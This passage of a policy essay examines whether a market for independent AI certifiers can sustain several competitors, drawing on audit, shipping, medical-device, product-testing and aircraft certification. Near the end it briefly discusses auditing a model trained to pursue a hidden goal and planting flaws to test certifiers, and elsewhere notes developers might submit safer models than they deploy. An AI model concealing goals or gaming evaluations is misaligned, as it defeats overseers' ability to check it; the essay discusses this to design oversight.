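3. Someone must complete all overdue work before the ship can trade under a new certificate. For ships less than 15 years old, the new society can check it. For older ships, the old society must do so.
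4. The new society carries out its own entry inspection and gives the flag state three working days to add instructions.
5. Repairs that are not yet due keep their original deadlines.

Older ships face a more demanding entry inspection. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* says that a ship of 20 years or more needs a full special survey, including an inspection of the hull in dock or, in some cases, underwater. EU law requires the old society to hand over the ship's complete history. Societies must report transfers and withdrawals of class within 72 hours to the database that port inspectors use.

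These controls cover only societies that accept the IACS quality scheme or want EU recognition. After the leading societies stopped classing many tankers that carried Russian oil in breach of sanctions, some owners found societies outside the main group to class their ships. These owners were avoiding sanctions, and not necessarily safety inspections.

For AI, a transfer rule could carry a developer's unresolved safety problems over to a new certifier. The new certifier would find it harder to confirm a repair, though, because methods for testing AI are less settled than methods for measuring a steel plate.

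### Medical devices: stricter licences and long queues

A company needs a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a national government, before it can sell a higher-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker or breast implant, in the EU. Manufacturers choose and pay the notified body, and can use one in any member state because its certificate is valid throughout the EU. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could therefore look for the most lenient body in the EU.

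From 1997, TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP secretly filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not inspect its business records or have the implants examined. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

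The European court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act on evidence of a problem. French appeal courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company said that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

TÜV Rheinland had thousands of other clients, so losing PIP's fees would hardly have mattered. The case shows how much a certifier can miss when it relies on documents and the client controls what it sees. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a hip implant with serious design flaws and found other notified bodies prepared to approve it.

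From 2013, the EU told notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers and test samples, and it sent joint teams to inspect the notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required every notified body to reapply for its designation and show that it employed suitable clinical and technical experts. It also required more evidence about each device.

The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 before the scandal to 20 when the regulation took effect in May 2021. Some did not apply for approval, and others were still waiting for it. Meanwhile, manufacturers had to replace about 23,000 old certificates. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, but the notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. An assessment typically took 13 to 18 months.

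Some manufacturers stopped selling medical devices, and hospitals warned of shortages. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for the others. About 50 certification bodies had qualified by 2025.

The market lost certifiers because government raised the entry requirements, not because there were too few customers. During the shortage, a manufacturer could not easily threaten to leave its notified body, since it might not find another. But manufacturers could lobby legislators, who found it hard to refuse a delay when patients might lose access to devices. A strict licence for AI certifiers could have similar results. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could keep releasing models while certifiers were scarce, so a shortage would at first reduce checking rather than the supply of products.

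### US product testing: small jobs and shared standards

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified versions of many kinds of electrical and other equipment. Its rules originally named only two organisations that could certify them, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. A smaller competitor, MET Laboratories, sued, and in 1988 OSHA opened certification to any laboratory that could demonstrate competence and independence. MET was the first new laboratory OSHA recognised, in 1989. OSHA now recognises about 20 laboratories.

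Manufacturers pay the laboratories, and demand extends well beyond workplaces because local electrical codes, insurers and large retailers often require certification too. UL's commercial arm, UL Solutions, is probably the largest supplier. It reports more than 80,000 customers worldwide, so losing one makes little difference to its income.

Small laboratories can compete because certifying a product such as a power tool usually costs only thousands of dollars. Laboratories also test to the same published standards, many of which UL's non-profit affiliate writes. OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular standards, so a newcomer can start with a few kinds of product and expand later. The CB Scheme, an international arrangement, reduces repeated testing by letting laboratories in more than 50 countries use one another's test reports.

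A customer can also switch laboratories one product at a time, which gives laboratories a reason to be quick and cheap, while the common standard limits how lenient they can be. OSHA audits the laboratories and can withdraw their recognition. The laboratories must also revisit factories to check that current products still match the tested sample.

The system can still fail if a manufacturer cheats. In 1980 the parent company of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that its subsidiary had obtained UL certification for circuit breakers by deception. Millions of the breakers were already in American homes, and some failed to cut off dangerous currents. UL had few competitors then, so the failure did not come from laboratories competing to be lenient. An AI developer could deceive a certifier in a similar way by submitting a safer version of a model than the one it used or sold.

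Standards may also arrive after a product has caused harm. Hoverboards became popular in 2015, and some of their batteries caught fire. UL introduced a safety test early in 2016, and federal officials told manufacturers to meet it. That July, companies recalled about half a million hoverboards. UL could design the test quickly because it knew from the fires what to look for. A test for catastrophic AI risks would be meant to prevent the very harm that could provide such evidence.

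### Aircraft certification: a few manufacturers check themselves

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for approving an airliner's design and certifying each aircraft before it can fly. Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger jets. A few other companies make business jets and engines, while Airbus and Embraer get their main approvals from authorities in Europe and Brazil.

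The FAA authorises units inside manufacturers to act on its behalf, rather than hiring competing private firms to do the checking. This system is called organization designation authorization, and by 2009 the FAA had moved the companies with older forms of delegation onto it. A unit's members are employees of the manufacturer, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they confirm that part of a design meets the rules. The FAA decides which work to delegate and supervises the unit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

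This arrangement gives the regulator access to people who know the aircraft well and saves public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting administrator told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself. US airliners also had a very good safety record while this system was in place, with no major fatal crash between 2009 and January 2025.

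#### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, and pilots had not received an adequate explanation of it.

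Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments. FAA staff did not assess the system as a whole and knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate.

A House of Representatives committee published a longer investigation in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, pressure to compete with Airbus and failure to share important information, as well as weak FAA oversight. Some Boeing employees who were meant to represent the FAA knew about safety problems but did not report them to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had seen possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

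The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA depended on one client for their whole salary, which is the extreme case of fee dependence. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour. Moving the work back into government would therefore not have been enough if senior officials were also too close to the company.

More certifiers might not have helped either if Boeing could have chosen among them. The most useful outside checks came from other governments. China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and European and Canadian authorities did their own reviews before letting it fly again. Before the crashes, they had relied heavily on the FAA's approval.

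Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual members of the units, manufacturers must disclose more about critical systems, and the law penalises managers who interfere with the members' work. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganised unit still left opportunities for retaliation. Even so, the government found it more practical to supervise the manufacturer's employees than to replace them, and in September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the agency had taken away years earlier.

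Unlike Boeing's unit, the evaluators that AI developers have promised to embed are employed by an outside organisation. But they too would work among the developer's staff and depend on the developer for information. If the developer also paid that organisation and could end its contract, the evaluators might face similar pressure.

### Comparing the five markets

The table uses the latest available figures for each market. The audit column covers only the FTSE 350, where the clients most closely resemble large AI developers.

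| | Company audits (UK) | Ship classification | Medical devices (EU) | Product testing (US) | Aircraft (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | 350 companies | Owners of about 73,000 ships | Thousands of manufacturers | Tens of thousands of manufacturers (estimate) | A few large manufacturers |
| **Certifiers** | Big Four and a few smaller firms | 12 IACS members and over 50 others | About 50 | About 20 | The FAA, with units inside manufacturers |
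| **Largest share** | PwC, 28% of audits | ABS, about 20% of tonnage | No reliable figure | No reliable figure; probably UL Solutions | FAA, 100% |
| **Who pays** | The company | Shipowner or shipyard | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer pays its unit; the public funds the FAA |
| **What creates demand** | Company law | Treaties, flag states and insurers | EU product law | Workplace rules, local codes, insurers and retailers | Aviation law |
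| **Entry and exit** | Mergers and Andersen's collapse cut eight large firms to four | National societies joined IACS; two large societies merged | Stricter rules cut about 80 bodies to 20, before a partial recovery | OSHA opened a market of two in 1988 | No competing private certifiers |
| **Notable failure** | Enron (a US case) | *Erika* | PIP breast implants | Federal Pacific circuit breakers | Boeing 737 MAX |

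Apart from customer numbers, these markets differ most clearly in whether a client can divide its work among certifiers. A shipowner can try a new classification society with one ship, and a manufacturer can send one product to a new laboratory. But a multinational normally hires one firm to take responsibility for its whole audit. An IVO's assessment under the FRONTIER Act would also cover a whole company, so a new certifier could not start with just part of a client's work.

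Competition is also easier when certifiers don't each have to invent their own methods. A US laboratory can obtain a published standard and buy the equipment it needs, and IACS members share some of the cost of writing rules. AI certifiers could share tests too, but they would then compete less to develop better ones.

Income from other industries also helps certifiers survive a bad year in one market. DNV works in energy, for example, and the Big Four sell tax advice and consulting. A specialist in frontier AI has no comparable income to fall back on.

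Legal requirements create reliable demand in all five markets, so they alone can't explain why some have many certifiers and others have few. Another factor is who else has to accept the certificate. Insurers approve classification societies and port officials inspect the ships, so a society that only pleases shipowners risks losing its value to them. These outside checks make it safer for governments to allow many competing societies. Marine insurers can learn from a long history of accidents, but insurers have almost no record to show which AI certifier best prevents a catastrophe.

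## What could keep several certifiers in business?

Governments could keep two or three certifiers in business in a market of six frontier developers by bringing in more customers, stopping one certifier from taking most of them, or paying part of the certifiers' costs. Each measure has a drawback. Assigning certifiers to developers would probably protect independence the most, but it would end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark count on to improve testing.

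In the earlier worked example, each of six developers pays $5 million a year and costs $2 million to assess, which leaves $3 million towards a certifier's annual fixed costs of $6 million. Three certifiers with two clients each break even, but one that loses a client runs a loss of $3 million a year. A remedy helps if it lets the market support another certifier or makes the existing three better able to survive a loss.

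### Bringing in more customers

#### Smaller developers

The FRONTIER Act would require perhaps eight to twelve developers to buy a compliance audit, but only the largest five to eight would have to hire an IVO. Congress could extend the IVO requirement to all of them. If four smaller developers joined the six and paid the full fee, the market could support five certifiers.

But a smaller developer would probably pay less because it has fewer models to examine. Suppose it pays $2 million a year and costs $1 million to assess. Four such companies would contribute $4 million in total after assessment costs, which is too little to support a fourth certifier, while six would contribute just enough. Alternatively, the three existing certifiers could each take two of the six small clients as well as two large ones. Each large client would then provide 36% of its certifier's income instead of 50%,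 and a certifier that lost a large client would run an annual deficit of $1 million instead of $3 million.

Ball warns that fixed thresholds based on a model's characteristics eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A $2 million fee would be about 0.6% of yearly AI spending for a company that had just reached the act's middle tier, and a $5 million fee would be 0.15% for one that had just reached the top tier. Lawmakers could require less frequent assessments of smaller companies, but certifiers would then earn less from them.

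#### Companies that use AI

Many more companies build products on AI models than train frontier models, and some already pay for outside checks. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS worked with Armilla AI on a third-party evaluation of its customer service tool in two languages, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* The evaluation covered performance, robustness, bias and fairness.

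Large certification companies also sell such services. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes from the British Standards Institution. One prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for the EU's rules, another tests whether products such as chatbots and summarisation tools work as intended, and the third assesses how a company manages a product's risks. The French company Bureau Veritas offers checks against the EU's AI Act, starting with chatbots, in several European countries (LeMagIT's *AI Act*).

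This work could make a certifier much less dependent on frontier developers. Suppose an assessment of an ordinary AI product brings in $100,000 and costs $50,000 to carry out. Sixty assessments a year would replace the $3 million contribution from one frontier client. A certifier with two frontier clients would need about 230 a year to keep each client's share of its fees within the accountants' 15% limit. A large testing company could probably find that many customers, but a small specialist would struggle to.

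However, checking whether a chatbot answers accurately doesn't teach a certifier to judge whether a model could evade human control. Broad coverage may therefore support a healthy certification industry with little frontier expertise. A certifier with hundreds of ordinary clients might decide that six difficult ones weren't worth the investment. A separate frontier licence, with its own requirements for staff and tests, would stop unqualified firms from taking the work, but qualified firms could still decline it.

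A certifier's wider business can also create new conflicts of interest. Bureau Veritas both advises its clients on how to comply and assesses them, and LeMagIT reports that its service relies on technology from Amazon Web Services. Amazon trains large models and might one day need a frontier certifier. A regulator would then have to decide whether a firm that depended on Amazon's tools could assess Amazon.

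#### Licences in several countries

Hadfield and Clark hope that certifiers licensed in many countries will have enough clients to compete. In the example, though, it would take two new developers to support a fourth certifier. Mistral is an obvious candidate, but a second is harder to find without including Chinese companies.

*Regulatory Markets* points out that the United States and China would not have to agree on standards, since each could license only the certifiers that achieved its own goals. But a certifier serving developers in both countries would also need both governments' permission to inspect the developers' most closely guarded technology. Two national markets therefore seem more likely than one shared market.

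Other countries could still create more work for certifiers. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If extra national requirements raised each developer's contribution from $3 million to $4 million, the six developers could support four certifiers. But if countries accepted each other's assessments, certifiers would lose much of this extra income. Hadfield and Clark also expect poorer countries to benefit from oversight that richer ones have already arranged, which could make more people safer without anyone paying for another certifier.

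#### Two certifiers for each developer

Governments could instead require each developer to hire two certifiers. Since the 1980s, France has required companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint at least two auditors from different firms. The auditors divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint opinion.

France's joint-audit rule has given firms outside the Big Four a way into large audits. Mazars, now part of Forvis Mazars, has been joint auditor of several of the country's biggest companies. Denmark dropped a similar rule for listed companies in 2005, and most of those companies then moved to a single auditor. This suggests that joint audits last mainly where the law requires them.

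The evidence on quality is less encouraging. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) found that French companies paid more for audits than comparable companies in Britain and Italy, without clear signs of better accounts. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) used a formal model to show how a large and a small auditor working together could do worse than one large auditor. Each may rely on the other's effort, and the client can side with whichever auditor's view suits it better.

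Suppose each developer's two certifiers share a fee of $6 million, and duplicated work raises the combined cost of assessing that developer from $2 million to $2.5 million. After assessment costs, the six developers would contribute $21 million instead of $18 million, still only enough for three certifiers. But each certifier would have four clients instead of two, with each client providing 25% of its income. A certifier that lost one client would run an annual loss of $0.75 million instead of $3 million.

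Joint assessment would also make changing certifiers easier. A developer could replace one while the other kept its knowledge of the company, and a new certifier could start by doing only part of an assessment. But each certifier would hold the secrets of four developers instead of two. If certifiers worked on the developers' own computers, a careless one could leak less. To stop one certifier from relying on the other, the government could make each responsible for particular findings and have them swap areas every few years.

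Two complete, separate assessments would reduce this problem further and could support up to six certifiers. But each developer would pay $10 million instead of $5 million, and its staff would have to answer many of the same questions twice.

### Dividing the customers

#### A limit on market share

Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting how much of the market one private regulator can serve. If no certifier could have more than a third of the clients, six developers would need at least three certifiers, each with at most two clients.

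A limit adds no revenue, so fees would have to rise if three certifiers couldn't otherwise survive. At the lowest costs in the earlier budget, keeping three certifiers instead of two would cost the six developers a total of $8 million more a year, the fixed cost of the third certifier. A government would have to decide whether a backup and some choice were worth that much.

A cap can also stop clients from switching. If three certifiers are full with two clients each, a dissatisfied developer can move only if another developer agrees to swap places or a fourth certifier enters the market. Its threat to leave, which is supposed to keep certifiers efficient, would have little force. A certifier that invented much better tests couldn't win a third client either.

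The limit also has uneven effects as the number of developers changes, because each certifier must have a whole number of clients. With eight developers, a certifier could have at most two, so the market would need four certifiers. With five developers, each certifier could have only one client and would depend on it for all its frontier income. Rounding the limit up to the next whole client would avoid this. Three certifiers could then serve five, seven or eight developers and still have room for at least one to switch, but with six developers they would have no spare places.

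A limit of one-half would allow more movement, but it would guarantee only two certifiers. The government would also need power to suspend a one-third limit in an emergency, because if one of three certifiers closed, the other two would each have to take a third client to keep all six developers covered.

#### Specialists for different dangers

Certifiers could also divide the work by risk. One group could test for help with biological weapons, another for cyberattacks and a third for loss of control. Every developer would then need a certifier of each type, so six developers would award 18 smaller contracts instead of six large ones.

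Specialisation could support more organisations without making them compete with each other. Suppose each specialist does a third of the work and gets $1 million from each client towards its fixed costs, or $6 million if it serves all six developers. If its fixed costs also fell to a third, or $2 million, each specialism could support three certifiers.

But a biology specialist needs secure computers, managers and lawyers just as a general certifier does. At the low end of the earlier budget, tests make up only about half of a certifier's fixed costs. If the same is true here, a specialist would spend $1 million on its tests and $3 million on everything else. Two specialists would need $8 million between them, but their clients contribute only $6 million, so each specialism would have a single certifier.

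A specialist with a monopoly could still be fairly independent, because it would have six clients and developers could not switch to a competitor. But it would have little reason to improve. Specialists could also miss dangers that span more than one specialty, such as an AI agent that hacks a laboratory to obtain dangerous biological data.

As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a general IVO subcontract parts of an assessment. An applicant for a licence would have to name its proposed subcontractors and describe their technical qualifications, and the IVO would remain responsible for the result. Two IVOs could then compete for clients while using the same biology specialist. This would save money, but a mistake by the specialist could appear in both reports.

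### Lowering the cost of entry

#### Shared testing facilities

Certifiers could share a facility that provides secure rooms, computing and some of the tests, instead of each paying for its own. Suppose the facility costs $5 million a year and halves each certifier's fixed costs from $6 million to $3 million. If the developers' total spending stays the same, $13 million of their $18 million contribution remains for the certifiers, which is enough to cover the fixed costs of four.

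Public funding for computing could also remove one form of dependence on developers. METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The investigators used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Free access may have been the only practical way to do the work quickly, but a developer that supplies the computing can also limit how much investigators use.

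The US government has considered providing this kind of infrastructure. *Regulatory Markets* notes that a 2023 executive order required the Secretary of Energy to develop tests and testing facilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, though his administration later supported developing an "AI evaluations ecosystem".

But if every certifier used the same tests, they could all miss the same danger, and developers might learn to prepare for those tests. Certifiers would also have less reason to invent new tests. A facility could avoid much of this by providing shared computers, security and basic software while leaving each certifier to design its own hardest tests. This would save less money, because the certifiers would still need their own researchers.

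#### Standard access terms

A standard contract could set out which models, records and employees a certifier may examine, how it must protect them and what it may publish. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators.

Clear terms also matter to a developer's staff, as a recent dispute at OpenAI shows. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A standard contract could specify which subjects employees may discuss with a certifier and protect those who answer honestly.

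The FRONTIER Act would make a good start by giving IVOs a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems. A developer could impose security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any serious restriction in its report. But each developer could write its own rules, so a new IVO might still face months of negotiation. The developer and the IVO would have to keep reports and supporting materials for five years, but the section on IVOs doesn't expressly require an old IVO to give its working papers to a new one. Ship classification societies, by contrast, must give their survey records to the new society.

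Standard terms would help new certifiers win clients but could make it harder for all certifiers to survive. In the earlier example, a $4 million switching cost let an existing certifier charge about $1.3 million a year more than a rival. If standard terms cut the switching cost to $1 million, that advantage would shrink by about $1 million, to about $0.3 million. If fees fell by the same amount, each client would contribute only $2 million, and six clients would support two certifiers instead of three.

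Easier switching would also help a developer escape a strict certifier. A transfer rule like the one for ships would reduce this risk by keeping the old certifier's demands and deadlines in force. The government could ask a developer to explain why it changed certifier soon after a critical report.

### Taking the choice of certifier away from developers

Jefferson Public Radio quotes California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan warning that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. None of the remedies so far removes that conflict of interest. A government could remove it by collecting a levy from developers, assigning each developer a certifier and paying the certifiers from the pooled money.

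#### The proposal for credit ratings

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to issuers after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose which agency gave the first rating to each new structured product, such as a security built from mortgages. The board could have assigned agencies at random or given more work to the more accurate ones. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings and could have bought others.

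The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, dropped the amendment and instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission's staff reported in December 2012, and the commission held a public discussion the following May but never adopted an assignment system. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might think an assigned agency's rating had government approval.

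The proposal therefore provides a design but no results. The strongest evidence that assignment can work is still the Gujarat trial, which combined assignment with central payment and re-checks of auditors' work. Credit ratings are also easier to check than AI assessments, because a board can eventually compare the ratings with actual defaults.

#### Assignment with six developers

In the worked example, each developer would pay $5 million into a fund, and the board would assign two developers to each of three certifiers. The certifiers would earn the same as before, but a developer could no longer threaten to leave or bargain down the fee. The levy could also depend on each company's AI spending, so that smaller developers paid less without becoming less attractive clients.

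The board would want to rotate certifiers occasionally so that they didn't become too close to one company. If assignments lasted three years, two of the six developers would change certifier in an average year. At $4 million per change, switching would cost $8 million a year, more than the fixed costs of a fourth certifier in the example. Six-year assignments would halve the cost but give a certifier's staff more time to become friendly with the developer's.

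Assignment also makes certifiers depend on the board instead of on their clients. A certifier that got all its frontier income from one fund might be reluctant to criticise the officials who ran it. Developers could lobby those officials to assign them gentler certifiers. A board with fixed terms, published reasons for its decisions and few members from the industry would be harder to influence, but the government would still have to appoint the right people.

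#### Public retainers

Under a less drastic scheme, the government would pay each licensed certifier a yearly retainer to keep staff and facilities ready. A $3 million retainer would let a certifier in the example break even with one client. Three retainers would cost $9 million a year, which is small compared with the $100 million a year proposed for a federal AI standards centre.

The certifiers could earn the money by repeating parts of one another's assessments, preparing for emergencies and developing tests that the government could publish. Each would then earn $13 million a year from two clients and the government, so one client would provide 38% of its income. That share would still be far above the accountants' limit, but the certifier could refuse a developer's demand without risking immediate closure.

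Retainers could also keep a poor certifier in business, and the money might disappear after an election or a budget dispute. *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that government oversight will need robust funding however much certifiers earn from the market. Multi-year contracts, with competition at renewal, would make the income more dependable without guaranteeing it permanently. The government could also take back some of the payment if a certifier missed a serious problem, as with the vigilant payments in *Both eyes open*.

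### Can certifiers compete without competing for clients?

Assigning certifiers to developers would remove developers' power to reward a lenient certifier, but it could also remove the reward for a better one. If the fee is fixed and developers choose freely, certifiers may compete on leniency, as in New York's emissions tests.

One solution is to let certifiers compete for the board's approval. The board would assign a third client to the certifier with the better record. That client would still take the certifier from breaking even to a profit of $3 million a year, but a developer would no longer control this reward.

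The record is hard to measure. With about 12 regular reports a year and very few disasters, the board couldn't learn much from results alone. It could instead give every certifier the same model with a planted flaw and see which ones found it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test at Anthropic, in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not.

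Repeated trials of this kind would give certifiers a reason to invest even if their clients couldn't leave. The board would also learn which kinds of access certifiers need. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed naturally, and certifiers could improve at the board's exercises without improving at real assessments. The trials also wouldn't test whether a certifier was willing to give a powerful company bad news.

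Certifiers could also check each other. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to watch their competitors and perhaps expose those that cheat. Secrecy in the AI market would ordinarily make this difficult because certifiers couldn't see each other's evidence, but joint assessments or paid re-checks would give them access. A certifier that expected to win more work by finding a rival's mistakes would have a reason to look carefully, though it might also exaggerate what it found.

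Certifiers could still face some market pressure if the board offered each developer a choice of two. A developer could then avoid a slow or disorganised certifier but would be less likely to get the most lenient one. With only three certifiers, though, this removes just one option. Having the board assign each developer a single certifier would protect independence better, and seems safer wherever the government can run credible trials of certifiers' skill. Without those trials, assignment would mainly guarantee certifiers an income.

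### Which remedies do existing laws use?

The existing and proposed laws concentrate on who may be a certifier and what it may see. They do much less to keep several certifiers in business.

| Remedy | What it changes | Result in the six-developer example | Use in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover smaller developers | More clients | Six small clients support a fourth certifier | FRONTIER Act covers some for audits, but not IVO assessments |
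| Cover companies that use AI | More income from other clients | 60 ordinary assessments replace one frontier client | Voluntary in California; EU requires outside checks for some products |
| License across countries | More clients or higher fees | Two new developers support a fourth certifier | No shared licence for frontier certifiers |
| Require two certifiers per developer | Lower fee dependence | Three certifiers have four clients each | None |
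| Limit market share to one-third | How clients are divided | At least three certifiers, with no spare places | None |
| Specialise by risk | Smaller contracts and lower fixed costs | Probably one certifier for each risk | FRONTIER Act allows specialist subcontractors |
| Share testing facilities | Lower fixed costs | Room for four certifiers | Some free public software |
| Standardise access | Lower switching costs | Could leave only two certifiers | FRONTIER Act gives a right of access but no standard contract |
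| Assign certifiers and pool fees | No dependence on a chosen client | Three certifiers break even | None |
| Pay public retainers | Lower net fixed costs | Each certifier can survive on one client | None |

California has begun to set common standards for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits required to comply with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, and an employee can't audit anything they were responsible for within the past year. Accountants in good standing automatically meet some of the requirements, which may make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market.

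The enacted text of SB 813 also requires each IVO to give the state summaries of its methods every year. These summaries could help newcomers learn from established certifiers. The state must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Both measures could lower the cost of entry.

According to Mondaq, an executive order Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September 2026 moved the deadline for IVO criteria up from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. It also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside frontier developers. If developers were required to accept them, some of California's voluntary demand would become compulsory, but it would still come mostly from the same few companies.

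At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary write conflict-of-interest rules and other rules "reasonably necessary" to administer IVO licensing. That authority might support a limit on fee dependence, but a cap on market share would be easier to challenge in court unless the bill's wording were clearer. The bill would also charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. Congress would have to amend the bill for the fee to fund certifiers or shared facilities.

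Timing could make these changes harder. The Government Accountability Office's first report on the IVO market would be due a year after the bill became law, probably about a year before the largest developers had to hire an IVO. The report could show a shortage of applicants but would include little evidence about fees, switching or independence. By the second report, most of those developers might already have contracts, and moving them to another certifier would be slow and expensive.

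## What could replace competition if the market is too small?

If six developers can support only one certifier, something other than the fear of losing clients has to keep it strict. An industry body could certify developers under government supervision, a public regulator could inspect them and charge them for it, or an insurer could risk its own money on their safety. Each arrangement stops developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, but all three need a capable government, and insurance can't cover the worst catastrophes.

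### A single industry body under government supervision

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US securities brokers. Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

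Congress would require every developer above a certain size to join a new body. The body would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that includes every leading American developer except xAI. Its board would combine company representatives with independent members, and developers would lend it safety staff to help write the rules.

Suppose a new model scores above a set level on the body's test for biological risks. The developer would have to run further safety tests and fix any serious problems before release. If it released the model without doing so, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court.

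In this first version, developers pay the body's costs through fees. To reduce each developer's financial leverage, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, replaced these fees with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest sellers of computing power and also train large models, so the levy would reduce their leverage less than it seems. He also proposed a minimum levy set by law, which would probably protect the body better.

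A developer couldn't escape a strict SRO by changing certifier, and obeying the SRO's rules wouldn't put it at a disadvantage because its rivals would have to obey them too. To keep the rules up to date, the supervising agency could set the SRO a deadline for a new rule and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. Thomas also expects members to police each other. Every rule burdens some developers more than others, so some member should always want the SRO to enforce it.

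That works less well for a rule that all members dislike, such as a long wait before every release, because six companies could fairly easily agree to keep it weak.

#### FINRA's record

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, or about $400,000 per firm. An AI body with a dozen members would need $5 million from each to raise $60 million.

FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a former head of enforcement who said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. It also cites research by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities disputes. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

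An AI body would have far fewer companies to watch, which should make misconduct easier to spot, but each member company would have much more influence. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas also wants independent members to outnumber industry members, by two or three, but each new independent member would need majority support from both groups. If the board had five industry members, any three of them could block a candidate they considered too strict.

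#### Supervision could turn it into a government agency

Closer government supervision could reduce industry control of a private body, but it could also remove the advantages of keeping that body private. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument from FINRA's history. In 1934 Congress left securities exchanges to govern themselves, with the Securities and Exchange Commission able to intervene if needed. After self-regulation proved inadequate, Congress gave the commission much more control in 1975.

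The courts have pushed in the same direction, because the US Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Blocking a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars, so an AI body would probably face similar demands for review, which might make it as slow as the agency it was supposed to improve on.

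Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same freedoms but in practice doesn't. A private body could pay engineers his benchmark of about $1 million a year, and the president couldn't dismiss its board. This is a good answer on staffing but a weaker one on speed, because his later design has the government approve all new rules, whereas the earlier one let minor changes take effect immediately.

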